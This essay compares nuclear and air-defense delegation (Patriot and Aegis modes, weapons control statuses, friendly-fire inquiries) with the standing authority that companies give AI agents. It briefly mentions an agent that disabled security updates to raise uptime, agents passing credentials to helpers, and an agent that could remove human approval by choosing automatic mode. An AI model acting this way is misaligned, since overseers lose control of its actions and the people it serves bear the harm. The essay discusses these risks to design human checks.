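Eisenhower delegated nuclear authority to a small number of people, but a company may run a thousand copies of one AI agent. The more holders there are, the more likely it is that at least one will make a mistake. Suppose each holder has a 1 percent chance of mistaking a particular false alarm for a real attack, and each judges independently. With seven officers, the chance that at least one is wrong is about 7 percent. With a thousand agents, at least one will almost certainly be wrong, and on average ten will be.

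Copies of the same model are unlikely to be independent, however. If they all reasoned exactly alike from the same data, there would be a 99 percent chance that none of them acted on the false alarm and a 1 percent chance that all thousand did. Real copies would fall between independence and this extreme, since they share their training but see different machines. Wrongly cutting off ten laptops is a nuisance, but cutting off a thousand may stop the business. A limit on each agent would not prevent all thousand from acting at once, so the owner needs a limit on what the copies do together.

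An agent can also pass on its authority by starting helper agents and lending them its credentials. Eisenhower did not want his commanders to pass on their authority without his approval. A sensible rule would grant authority to one identified agent only, so that a helper has to ask for its own.

When a new general took over a command, someone could brief him. When a software supplier updates the model behind an agent, the company using it has in effect appointed a new commander, and may not notice. The 1968 orders took effect only after the briefings. Similarly, an agent's authority could lapse at each update and resume only once the new version has passed the same tests as the old one.

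### Who interprets the grant

A 1957 draft, posted on the website The President and the Bomb under the title *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons*, let the operational commander judge when "urgency of time and circumstances" ruled out asking the president. The word "clearly" in the later text sounds stricter, but the commander was still the only person in a position to apply that standard.

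An agent's owner can do better, because the agent does not need to judge whether there is time to ask. It can page the person on duty, and a separate timer can release it to act if no answer comes within, say, sixty seconds. The timer has to run outside the agent's reach, and it should apply only to actions the owner has already judged safe enough to take without an answer. Otherwise an intruder could get a harmful action released by keeping the person on duty from seeing the page.

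Unforeseen cases are harder. Eisenhower relied on his commanders to know the spirit of the instructions as well as the letter. An agent built on a language model, unlike a fixed automatic system, can also make a reasonable guess at what its owner meant. But a plausible guess can be wrong in ways the owner never considered, as with the agent that turned off security updates to improve uptime. When the owner's instructions don't cover a case, Zeltser's rule is the safer default, and the agent should ask a person before any step it cannot undo.

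The "Sino-Soviet" orders suggest a more ordinary danger, that the wording of a standing order can become outdated even when the case looks familiar. A security manager may authorize an agent to cut off "contractor accounts" during an attack, and a year later the hospital may have moved its night nurses onto contractor accounts. The agent would then cut off the nurses while following its instructions exactly. Johnson's advisers took four years to correct one word that covered a third of humanity, although the war plan had already changed. A company's systems change every week, so whoever changes them needs to know which standing permissions refer to them.

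## Engagement modes and weapons control orders in air defense

An air defense commander may need to widen or narrow a standing order several times in a day, and has two separate controls for doing so. The engagement mode sets which steps of an engagement a weapon system performs without an operator. The weapons control status is an order (free, tight or hold) that sets how sure a unit must be of a target before firing. Because the mode applies to the machine and the status to the crew, the two can conflict.

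According to CNAS (2021), a defense think tank, the US military began automating parts of its air defenses in response to the kamikaze raids off Okinawa in 1945, and the threat of atomic bombers then sped up the work.

### The steps of one engagement

The U.S. Army's (2020) field manual on air and missile defense divides an engagement into steps that all the services follow under slightly different names. Suppose an object appears on the radar of a Patriot battery, which fires missiles from mobile launchers at aircraft and ballistic missiles. At detection, the crew knows only that something is there. Classification establishes what kind of object it is, such as a cruise missile, and a related check separates real threats from decoys. Identification establishes whether the object is friendly or hostile.

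Ballistic missiles are much easier to identify than aircraft. They have a distinctive flight path, and crews generally treat them as hostile, whereas both sides may fly the same type of aircraft. Commanders may declare an aircraft hostile if it begins to attack, appears ready to attack, or does not give a friendly identification code. A missing code is weak evidence by itself because the identification equipment on a friendly aircraft can fail.

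The defenders then work out where and when the object will strike, assign a launcher, fire, and assess whether they need to shoot again. Suppose each interceptor has a 70 percent chance of destroying the target. Two interceptors fired together will succeed 91 percent of the time if their misses are independent, which meets the manual's sample goal of letting less than 10 percent of threats through. Firing one, checking the result, and firing again only after a miss has the same success rate but uses 1.3 interceptors on average instead of two. But checking takes time, and in the earlier example of a supersonic missile, the ship had about six seconds left after a miss, which is too little for a person to look and decide.

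*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how Patriot's two engagement modes divide these steps. Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist, began working on the system in the late 1970s.

| Step | Semi-automatic mode | Automatic mode |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Radar and computer | Radar and computer |
| Classification | Computer, with outside information from the crew | Computer, with outside information from the crew if there is time |
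| Identification | Computer or crew | Computer or crew |
| Assignment | Operator, with the computer's help | Computer |
| Firing | Only if the operator authorizes it | Computer fires unless the operator stops it |
| Assessment | Operator or computer | Operator or computer |

In a Patriot manual, the U.S. Army (2016) lists automatic and manual identification modes separately from the two engagement modes. A crew could therefore let the computer identify every object and still decide whether to fire.

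The table also shows how much the operator depends on the computer even in semi-automatic mode. If the computer classifies an airliner as a missile, the operator sees a missile and has a few seconds to question the label. Requiring the operator's approval to fire protects against a wrong label only if the operator has another source of information, such as a flight schedule or a call to a neighboring unit.

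### Aegis and its doctrine statements

Aegis is the system of radar, computers and missiles that defends many US Navy warships. The Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021) describes a system designed to cover everything "from detection to kill", with a radar that can track more than 100 targets. A crew working through every step by hand for 100 targets would fall behind at once.

The U.S. Department of Defense's *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a specification for ship combat system manuals, distinguishes manual, semiautomatic and automatic ways of pairing a threat with a weapon. The manuals must also cover pairing when damage or a breakdown disables part of the system, and must list reaction times and the directions in which a weapon cannot safely fire. Captains need these facts because they decide beforehand what the ship may do automatically.

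They put those decisions into the computer as doctrine statements. *Fire Control Systems*, a Navy training text, explains that these statements define automatic actions for targets that meet specific conditions. The operators choose the numbers in each statement. The real numbers are secret, but an invented statement might tell the computer to fire if an object is closing on the ship, flies faster than 250 meters per second, stays below 50 meters and gives no friendly code.

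A sea-skimming missile at 300 meters per second and an altitude of 10 meters meets all four conditions, so the ship fires. An airliner at 10,000 meters fails the altitude condition, so the ship does not fire. But a friendly fighter with a broken transponder, returning low at 260 meters per second, also meets all four, and the ship would fire on it. The crew could add a condition that exempts anything in the fighters' return corridor, but that would also exempt an enemy missile flying down the corridor. Each added condition lowers the risk of firing on a friendly or civilian aircraft but raises the risk of letting a missile through.

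The action need not be a shot. One statement might only sound an alarm and another might assign a missile and wait for an officer, so a crew can give the computer different amounts of authority for different kinds of target. In each case people still exercise judgment, but they do it hours before the attack. They can then think carefully and test the rule on recordings of ordinary air traffic, which they couldn't do with a missile 20 seconds away. The disadvantage is that the rule doesn't account for anything that changes after it is written.

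### Why Patriot treats missiles and aircraft differently

One of the contractor's engineers told Hawley that the logic of Patriot's automatic mode derived from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Few harmless objects fly there, and a government facing nuclear war will tolerate a great deal of risk. Patriot works in lower airspace full of friendly and civilian aircraft, where Hawley found its rules too "brittle", meaning unreliable in unusual or ambiguous situations.

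When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews switched to automatic to stop Iraqi Scud ballistic missiles, a process Hawley considers too complex and too fast for a person to take part in directly. People still authorize shots at aircraft, and according to the Army's 2020 manual, a Patriot crew typically fires at one only after an authority outside the unit orders it by voice or data link.

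The split follows the principle behind Bundy's four emergencies, that advance authority is easier to justify when time is short and a mistake would do less harm. A ballistic missile leaves little time to respond and is hard to mistake for an airliner. The weakness of the split is that the computer's classification decides which rule applies, so an aircraft wrongly labeled a ballistic missile loses the protection of the outside order. This kind of error contributed to one of two Patriot attacks on friendly aircraft in 2003.

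Hawley mainly objects that automatic mode is close to all-or-nothing. The crew can stop a shot but has few ways to influence the computer's reasoning before then. Designers set those limits long before any crew arrives. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report on military AI by the advocacy group ARI, argues more generally that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a weapon enters service.

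The name of the mode can also mislead. US rules have long required "positive human control" of such weapons, but Hawley thinks nobody has clearly defined the phrase, and it can amount to having somebody at the console. Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic.

### C-RAM and the aircraft overhead

C-RAM stands for counter-rocket, artillery and mortar. According to We Are The Mighty's *How the Army shoots down enemy mortars and rockets*, the gun version is the Navy's Phalanx moved onto land, which its manufacturer, Raytheon, offered when the Army wanted protection for bases in Iraq. The same equipment sends nearby artillery units the location the enemy fired from.

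C-RAM has very little time to respond, since a rocket that travels five kilometers at an average of 300 meters per second lands in about 17 seconds. If a request for permission to fire passed through four headquarters and each took five seconds, the answer would arrive about three seconds after impact. The Army's manual therefore exempts C-RAM from the usual chain of approvals and gives the lowest level authority to fire, within the rules of engagement and the weapons control status.

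A mortar round in flight is almost certainly hostile, so C-RAM crews rarely have trouble identifying the target. The greater danger is that the gun's shells hit a friendly helicopter beyond it. Crews therefore need to know what else is in the air, and they have to do much of that checking beforehand. The manual requires them to combine early warning with an airspace control plan, which can separate friendly aircraft from the gun's fire by place, altitude, heading and time. For example, a base might have all its helicopters approach from the south and never fire the gun in that direction. In the manual's list of engagement tasks, clearing the target area also comes before the order to fire.

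Predicting the impact point also helps, because a gun doesn't have to fire at a rocket that will miss. On the last day of the US withdrawal from Afghanistan in 2021, C-RAM shot down one of five rockets aimed at Kabul airport, according to Defense Daily. Three others landed outside the airfield, and the fifth landed inside it without endangering anyone.

### Weapons free, weapons tight and weapons hold

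The American services share one set of definitions for weapons control status. Under *weapons hold*, the most restrictive status, a unit may fire only in self-defense or when a proper higher authority orders it. Under *weapons tight*, the normal status, it may fire only at targets identified as hostile under the current rules of engagement. Under *weapons free*, the least restrictive, it may fire at any target not positively identified as friendly under those rules.

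Weapons tight and weapons free differ only in how they treat unidentified objects. Suppose an air defense crew tracks 100 aircraft near a base and identifies 90 as friendly and 4 as hostile, but cannot identify the other 6. Under weapons hold, the crew may attack none of them without an order except in self-defense. Under weapons tight it may attack 4, and under weapons free it may attack 10. If five of the six unknowns are friendly aircraft with faulty equipment, weapons free endangers five friendly aircrews to attack one more enemy. Weapons free makes sense mainly where friendly aircraft are rare or a single missed enemy would be catastrophic.

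A commander can apply a status to one type of weapon, one block of airspace or one type of aircraft. The same unit can therefore be at weapons free against small drones and weapons tight against crewed aircraft.

### When the mode and the status disagree

Suppose a Patriot battery is in automatic mode because its commander expects ballistic missiles. The crew receives an order to go to weapons hold because friendly transport planes are about to cross the area. They acknowledge the order and take their hands off the controls. Then a radar fault makes the computer classify one of the transports as an incoming missile.

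Under weapons hold, the crew has no permission to shoot at a transport, but in automatic mode the computer fires unless somebody stops it. The crew therefore has to act to comply with the order. It can switch to semi-automatic mode or use the "engage hold" command, which stops the computer from automatically attacking one specified target. Only Patriot and THAAD, a longer-range system against ballistic missiles, have that command, and the Army mainly uses it to avoid firing twice at the same target. Engage hold protects a transport only if somebody notices its false label in time.

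Designers can reduce the problem by building the status into the software, so that it blocks fire at anything the status protects. Someone still has to enter each new status, and the block works only if the computer classifies the target correctly.

The opposite combination can be too slow. Suppose the crew has weapons free but the machine is in semi-automatic mode, and 20 hostile drones will arrive within a minute. The crew is authorized to attack all of them, but if each approval takes five seconds, the operator can approve only 12 shots in that minute and the other 8 drones get through.

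In Iraq in 2003, commanders also put launchers on standby while leaving the mode on automatic, and the Navy lost a jet because an officer did not realize how the two controls worked together. The owner of an AI agent also has two controls, the written policy on what the agent may do and the settings that determine what happens when nobody answers a request. A manager who changes only the policy leaves the agent in the same position as the Patriot battery at weapons hold, with its old settings still in effect.

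### Who may change each setting

Different people control the mode and the status. The joint force commander, who is in charge of the whole operation, approves the rules of engagement. This commander also normally names an area air defense commander, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Countering Air and Missile Threats* (2017). The area air defense commander, or a subordinate with delegated authority, declares the weapons control status for a stated area and time. The commander of the air forces often holds this position, so an Army officer can lead a Patriot battery without deciding what it may shoot at.

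After the 2003 incidents, the Air Force took away Patriot units' authority to fire without its specific approval, even in self-defense. Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often leaves too little time to get that approval. The decision in effect took Patriot out of the war. Luckily, Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles. Similar restrictions were still in place when Hawley wrote in 2017.

The crew can quickly change the engagement mode with a switch at its own console, following Army guidance on when to do so. A new weapons control status, however, has to come down the chain of command. If an order passes through five headquarters and each takes 20 seconds to read and forward it, the last unit gets it after 100 seconds. Data links can cut this delay, but a status change is still suited to setting rules for the next hour and cannot deal with a missile that arrives in 29 seconds.

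A commander controls fire at a single target with a fire control order, sent by voice or data link. "Cease fire" stops the unit from firing again at the target but lets missiles already in the air continue. "Hold fire" also requires the unit to stop those missiles if technically possible. An officer who has just recognized the target as a friendly plane therefore needs to say "hold fire".

The Army also classifies units by how closely higher headquarters supervises them. Under *centralized control*, a unit must get permission before each attack. Under *decentralized control*, it attacks on its own while headquarters monitors it and intervenes when necessary. *Autonomous operations* begin when a unit loses all contact with its headquarters; the term refers to this isolation, not to automation. The unit's commander then takes full responsibility and follows the rules, status and orders in force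 before the link failed. If the last status was weapons free, the unit may go on attacking unidentified aircraft even after friendly planes have returned to the area.

The area air defense commander sets a baseline warning level for air attack. Subordinate commanders, who know local conditions, may raise the level for their own regions to prepare people quickly, but only the area commander may lower the baseline. Delegating this power is fairly safe because a warning does not by itself permit anyone to fire. The same rule could suit other kinds of alert.

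### What AI adds to air defense

The pressure to automate more of these decisions comes partly from the number of incoming missiles and drones. Aviation Week's *U.S. Army's Air Defense Focus Shifts* reports that the US Army command responsible for air defense in the Middle East shot down more than 1,200 of them over 14 months of the Iran war. That averages about three a day, but attacks come in waves. Despite the criticism of automatic mode, Hawley accepts that an attack by many ballistic missiles at once could overwhelm operators who approve each shot or who watch the machine too closely to let it work.

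Assigning weapons becomes very complicated in such an attack. With 20 incoming threats and 8 launchers that can each reach all of them, there are 8^20 ways to give each threat a launcher, or more than a billion billion. The Army has been building the Integrated Air and Missile Defense Battle Command System, a network to connect radars and launchers that previously worked only within their own systems. A larger network creates more options and therefore more work for software. Ordinary optimization programs can do much of this work without an AI agent.

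Public documents give little evidence that AI agents choose engagement modes or weapons control statuses in American air defense. Recent public orders on counter-drone weapons mostly concern buying and approving equipment. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted to shorten one kind of approval for tested systems from months to days or weeks. Under a further memo, dated November 5, officials were to record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone equipment as a "risk of inaction", according to *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026). These records make the risks of refusing visible, and they will push officials toward approving requests unless somebody records mistaken shots and near misses just as carefully.

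AI could help without taking part in the firing decision. For example, an agent could draft doctrine statements, test each one against months of recorded air traffic, and show the crew every friendly aircraft the system would have attacked under that statement. The crew would still choose which statements to load, and would see the agent's mistakes while there was time to correct them.

### An agent that picks the mode

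Letting an agent choose the mode would be a much bigger step. A crew switches to automatic when it decides that the situation no longer allows it to approve each shot. An agent that made the switch would be deciding whether people are asked to approve shots at all. The U.S. Department of Defense's directive on these weapons, *Autonomy in weapon systems*, requires clear procedures for trained operators to turn system functions on and off, which at least assumes that operators control the switching.

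A fixed automatic system could also change its own mode, under a rule such as "go to automatic if five ballistic missiles appear within a minute". The crew can read that rule and predict what the machine will do. An agent with the goal of protecting the base might instead weigh radar tracks, intelligence reports and how slowly the operator has been responding. It could make better choices than the rule would produce on most days, but the crew would have more trouble predicting when it would stop asking for their approval. It might also conclude that automatic mode always protects the base best.

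The agent's sources of information matter as much as its reasoning. Suppose a radar fault creates a false attack once in 1,000 days, and a crew that checks with a neighboring unit is still fooled one time in twenty. The crew will wrongly switch to automatic about once in 20,000 days. An agent that relies on the faulty radar alone will do so about once in 1,000 days, and the false tracks will already be there for it to attack. An agent with access to the neighbor's radar could make the same check faster than the crew. Independent evidence therefore weakens the case against the agent, though an enemy who can feed it false data may be able to corrupt both sources.

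Zeltser's rule of reserving irreversible actions for people needs care when applied to mode changes. Anyone can reverse the change in a second, but a missile may launch during that second. An owner should therefore judge a mode change by the worst action it allows. Restricting the agent to cautious changes, such as from automatic to semi-automatic, would not make it safe, because an enemy who tricked it into making such a change during a real attack could disarm the base.

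A better arrangement is for the agent to recommend automatic mode and a person to confirm it. If 20 missiles are on the way and each approval takes five seconds, approving every shot takes 100 seconds, while approving the change of mode takes five. The person makes only one decision and can spend the available time on the most important question, whether the attack is real.

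## When air defenses fired on the wrong target

A person with time to check whether an attack is real can still be wrong. Between 1988 and 2024, American air defenses shot down an airliner, an allied jet and two of the US Navy's own jets, and in three of the four cases a person approved the shot. Soldiers call a mistaken attack on one's own or allied forces *fratricide*. The official findings are detailed enough to show how much of the blame belongs to standing authority and how much to bad identification data, poor training or lack of time.

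### A Tornado mistaken for a missile

Early on March 23, 2003, an American Patriot missile hit a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq, killing both crew members. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarizes the British inquiry. The Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when its radar display showed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, heading straight for the battery. The crew had about a minute to decide. It checked for a friendly identification code, got no reply, and fired.

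The crew broke no rules. It had standing authority to fire at anti-radiation missiles in self-defense, and the object met all the computer's criteria for one. Those criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, though the inquiry thought they should have reflected the known threat from Iraq. They were so broad that a jet descending normally toward its airfield could meet them. Because the criteria determined what counted as a missile, their breadth in effect widened the crew's authority to fire.

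Two identification codes could have exposed the mistake. The battery had not loaded the unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used. The Tornado did not send the encrypted one, probably because of a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. If that failure kept the aircraft from sending either code, loading the unencrypted one would not have helped.

The battery also lacked its communications equipment, which was still on the way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio relay through a neighboring battery. The inquiry thought a wider picture of the airspace would probably have helped the crew recognize the jet.

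A crew member approved this shot, so requiring the crew's approval did not protect the jet. Requiring approval from headquarters might have, if the relay could have carried the question and the answer within a minute. Waiting would probably have prevented the shot too, because the computer would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed. But the crew had learned to engage early, and waiting would have been dangerous if the target had been a missile.

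### A Navy jet and the automatic setting

On April 2, 2003, two Patriot missiles hit an F/A-18 returning to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, according to The Register (2004). The computer had classified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. When an officer ordered the launchers from standby to ready, the engagement mode was still automatic, and the computer fired.

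The standing authority was partly at fault here, because the mode let the computer fire at anything it labeled a ballistic missile. Case-by-case approval would have given an operator a chance to stop the shot, but they would have seen the same wrong label, and Patriot crews had learned to trust the display.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defense secretary, found three broader weaknesses. The encrypted identification system performed very poorly, as it had in training exercises. Patriot, Aegis and radar aircraft did not share a common picture of the sky. Patriot's "largely automatic" procedures suited a heavy missile attack, but this war involved nine ballistic missile engagements among some 41,000 coalition flights. In a third incident, an American pilot attacked a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy one.

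The share of Patriot's targets that are friendly depends heavily on the ratio of friendly aircraft to enemy missiles. The board estimated that Patriot units had millions of opportunities to observe friendly aircraft. If there were two million, and each carried a one-in-a-million chance of an error that led to a shot, Patriot would fire at two friendly aircraft on average. With nine real missiles, two of its 11 targets would be friendly, which is what happened with the American batteries. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles, the same error rate would have made two targets in 902 friendly. An automatic setting that is acceptable in one war can therefore be unacceptable in another, even with the same software.

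### Why people supervise automation badly

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado could have chosen not to fire, and *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) tries to explain why it fired. The general in charge of the Army's air defense center had asked Hawley's team to investigate what he saw as operators' "absolute trust in automation".

Hawley traces that trust to decisions made years earlier. Engineers automated many functions and left operators whatever the system could not handle, without working out what that was or whether a person could do it. Tests showed that the software sometimes misclassified aircraft, but developers never fully dealt with the problem and trainers did not warn the crews. Patriot's apparent success against Scuds in 1991 then made people more confident in the system. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army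 describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), operators spent the next 12 years training mainly on ballistic missiles, and some of the skills they needed to track aircraft weakened.

Crews trained mostly on fixed drills. They got good at these, and their evaluations tested little else, so they believed they were ready for combat. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions. Its own board of inquiry found Patriot "too lethal to be placed in the hands of crews" with such limited training.

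Supervision is difficult even for a well-trained crew. If a machine is right 999 times in 1,000, a supervisor who agrees with it every time is also right 999 times and gets almost no practice in disagreeing. When the machine is wrong, the supervisor has to spot the error within seconds, often on a display that the same machine produces. People who approve an AI agent's proposals face a similar problem.

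Hawley's account reconstructs events from documents, interviews and observation of crews, and the general who requested it already suspected that operators trusted the machine too much. It does not prove that a better-trained crew would not have fired on the Tornado. But the British inquiry also found that crews learned to trust the system and got little practice in recognizing false alarms. Hawley recommended making soldiers the real decision-makers and training them better for that role. The Defense Science Board also wanted operators to have more control, and according to Hawley it called for training scenarios that contained surprises.

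### Iran Air 655

People can also misread a machine that is working properly. On July 3, 1988, the cruiser USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, a joint military and civilian airfield. About seven minutes later the ship shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. According to the Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), the captain had less than five minutes to decide.

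A crew member detected a military identification code and announced that the aircraft was an Iranian F-14 fighter. The code may have come from another aircraft, because the operator had set the equipment to receive replies from the area around the airfield and did not move that window as the airliner flew on. As the aircraft came within about 12 miles, another crew member reported that it was descending, although it was climbing and the ship's Aegis system had recorded its altitude correctly. The captain ordered the launch 20 to 30 seconds after the first report of a descent.

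The captain made this decision himself, but under a standing permission that had recently become clearer. After the attack on the *Stark* in 1987, new rules stated that commanders did not have to be shot at before responding.

Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, concluded that the captain had acted reasonably and that neither error was critical. The aircraft was flying straight at the ship from a partly military airfield and did not answer warnings. Crowe thought that without the F-14 report the crew would have kept the label "unidentified assumed hostile" and acted much the same. If so, the main fault was the presumption that an unknown aircraft was hostile until proved otherwise. The airliner had little chance to disprove this because, according to Snopes, the *Vincennes* sent its warnings on military and civilian emergency frequencies and never on the air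 traffic control frequencies that an airline crew was most likely to answer.

Crowe's defense of the captain deserves some caution. Crowe had first told the public that the plane was diving and outside its air corridor, but investigators found that it was climbing and inside the corridor, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. Nobody was disciplined, according to the newspaper's *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*.

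Approval from a more senior officer would probably not have saved the airliner, because that officer would have heard the same false reports with even less time to question them. It might have helped if someone on the ship had compared the reported altitude with the display. Crowe recommended that senior watch officers confirm such reports, and that designers consider making Aegis show whether a contact was climbing or descending.

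An automatic rule that used the recorded altitude would have correctly classified the aircraft as climbing. But a rule to fire at any unidentified aircraft that approached and ignored warnings would still have led to the same 290 deaths.

### USS Gettysburg

On December 22, 2024, because of bad data and poor supervision, the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* in the Red Sea mistook two F/A-18s about to land on the carrier *Harry S. Truman* for anti-ship missiles from the Houthis, a Yemeni rebel group. It fired a missile at each jet. The first jet's crew ejected before the missile hit, and the second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind its target. Nobody suffered a major injury, according to U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025).

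The Navy had launched strikes on Yemen hours earlier, and the Houthis had retaliated sooner than expected. Air Force Times (2025) reports that observers on the *Gettysburg* thought all friendly aircraft had landed, and that the crew's system listed the two jets as "unknown". The ship's identification equipment and its data link with other units had been failing for weeks. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the watch team did not know the identification system was not working. The cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days operating with the carrier's group.

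The captain decided to fire, so a person approved this shot too. Unlike Crowe in 1988, the investigators judged the decision wrong given the information available, and the Navy removed the captain from command. According to Breaking Defense, the investigators also criticized the crew for relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology. The fleet commander accepted some of the blame for failing to assess how much risk had built up in the group. The identification fault also affected other ships, and the Navy has spent more than $55 million to fix weaknesses in Aegis.

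Someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us," but for almost five minutes after the first report the battle watch captain, a senior officer on duty, gave no order to hold fire, cease fire or break off the engagement. The ship had fired both missiles within about a minute. An immediate order to stop firing would have been too late for the first jet but might have prevented the second launch.

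A commander could also set the rules so that permission to fire at unidentified objects narrows automatically when identification equipment fails. This would have helped on the *Gettysburg* only if the ship had detected the failure, because nobody had reported it to the watch team.

### The war with Iran in 2026

The military has released much less about the fratricides in the war with Iran. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), a statement from the US command for the Middle East, reported that Kuwaiti air defenses mistakenly shot down three American F-15E fighters during an Iranian attack on March 1, US time. All six crew members survived. The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that a Kuwaiti fighter was responsible, which The War Zone could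 not confirm. If the report is right, the automatic mode of a ground battery did not cause the shootdowns. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026) lists the three jets among 81 American aircraft lost or damaged by early October.

On December 4, an American aircraft brought down an F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz, and rescuers recovered the pilot in good condition. *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz* (Pitas and Lang, 2026) reports that the military's preliminary explanation is "incorrect targeting" after several Iranian drone and missile attacks. The Pentagon will now use that phrase instead of "friendly fire", according to *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (Toropin, 2026). These reports don't yet provide evidence about whether a different approval rule would have helped.

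### The cost of holding fire

Cautious settings can also lead to deaths. The *Stark*'s Phalanx gun was still on standby when the Exocets hit, and 37 sailors died. On standby, the gun could not have stopped the missiles, though it might have missed them in automatic mode too. The crew had not rejected automatic fire on principle. Less than 14 months later, the *Vincennes* shot down the airliner under rules that the Navy had revised because of the *Stark*.

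A single missile that gets past air defenses can kill many people. The Register describes how a Patriot battery failed to intercept a Scud at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, in 1991, and 28 Americans died. A software fault caused the failure, so the case is evidence of the harm a miss can do, not of the harm of requiring approval. In 2003, Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and none of them killed anyone or caused damage.

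Suppose every Patriot shot in 2003 had needed an operator's approval, and the operator had caught one of the two wrong labels but hesitated too long over one of the nine real missiles. One aircraft would have survived, with one or two people aboard, and one missile would have got through. The missile would have killed far more people than the extra caution saved if it had hit a barracks, as one did at Dhahran, but no one if it had landed in empty desert. The case for approving each shot therefore depends on how often operators catch errors and how often they delay a necessary shot, and the public findings include neither rate.

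Some people who want humans to make lethal decisions make an exception for air defense. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, argues that autonomous weapons cannot replace human judgment in close ground combat but may work in structured airspace, where targets are easier to tell apart. This argument applies better to ballistic missiles high above a battlefield than to the crowded skies over Kuwait or the Gulf. Human approval can also fail. When Ramos led a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan, radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all pointed to the same place, so Ramos authorized fire, which wounded two Rangers.

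Other remedies take no time during an attack, so they avoid the choice between speed and caution. The Defense Science Board recommended safe return corridors for friendly aircraft. The head of the RAF's Strike Command wanted every aircraft to pass an identification check with a controller after takeoff, which might have revealed the Tornado's fault while the plane was still on its way to Iraq.

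## Limits of place, time and target on advance authority

The Defense Science Board recommended safe return corridors, which are one of many kinds of rule that permit or forbid firing in a particular place for a particular period. Such rules let a commander grant standing authority where a mistake would do little harm and withhold it elsewhere.

### Zones and corridors in the air

A weapon engagement zone is a block of airspace in which one kind of weapon is normally assigned to attack enemy aircraft. A fighter engagement zone is assigned to fighter aircraft, and a missile engagement zone to long-range missiles fired from the ground or a ship. A short-range air defense engagement zone is assigned to guns and small missiles, and often surrounds a single site inside a larger missile zone.

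A Patriot battery might cover everything within 60 km of a base while fighters patrol farther out. If an enemy jet crosses the 60 km line, the pilot chasing it breaks off and leaves it to the battery. The battery's crew then has less reason to fear that an approaching aircraft is friendly, but the crew must still follow the weapons control status.

A joint engagement zone puts fighters and missiles in the same airspace at once. According to *JP 3-52*, the US military's manual on airspace control, this works only if the defenders can reliably tell friendly, neutral and enemy aircraft apart. Otherwise commanders should give fighters and missiles separate zones. Patriot batteries in 2003 would not have met this condition, because their encrypted identification system performed very poorly.

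An air corridor is a route reserved for friendly aircraft so that their own side does not fire on them. Defenders can identify an aircraft by its position in the corridor, which helps when its electronic identification has failed, as the Tornado's probably had. But an enemy who learns the route can fly it too. *JP 3-52* warns of this risk with drones, which are hard to tell apart on radar. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Airspace Control* (2024) advises defenders to check electronic identification against at least one other source, and an aircraft's position in a corridor could be that source.

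### Rules that work without a controller

Zones and corridors are forms of procedural control, which relies on published rules. These rules are cruder than a controller's directions, but they still work without radar or radio, so *JP 3-52* calls for plans that let units fall back on them when positive control fails. Cruise missiles and long-range rockets need procedural control from the start because they are hard to track on radar, so planners reserve airspace for their launch, flight and impact.

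In the second battle of Fallujah, in November 2004, Marine planners obtained a control zone 30 nautical miles across and 30,000 feet high over a city about five miles square. Helicopters flew at or below 5,000 feet, and airplanes at or above 9,000. The 4,000-foot gap kept them apart even when no controller was watching a particular pair of aircraft. The drawback of such a rule is that a pilot who wants to descend for a better look at a target has to ask first.

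### One kill box from opening to closing

A kill box is a block of ground and the air above it in which forces may attack targets on the surface without further coordination with the commander who set it up. *Kill Box Update* (Neuenswander, Bielinski and Smith, 2008) traces how the term's meaning changed. In the 1991 Gulf War, the boxes were grid squares 30 nautical miles long and slightly narrower, or about 2,600 square kilometers each at Baghdad's latitude. By the 2003 invasion of Iraq, planners were calling every square on the map a kill box, whether or not forces had permission to attack there, and might send a crew to one to refuel. A 2005 manual separated the permission from the map grid, so that a kill box now exists only where a commander has established one.

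The manual also introduced blue and purple kill boxes. In a blue kill box, aircraft may attack surface targets without further coordination. In a purple one, artillery and other surface weapons may also do so, usually with an altitude limit that keeps shells and aircraft apart.

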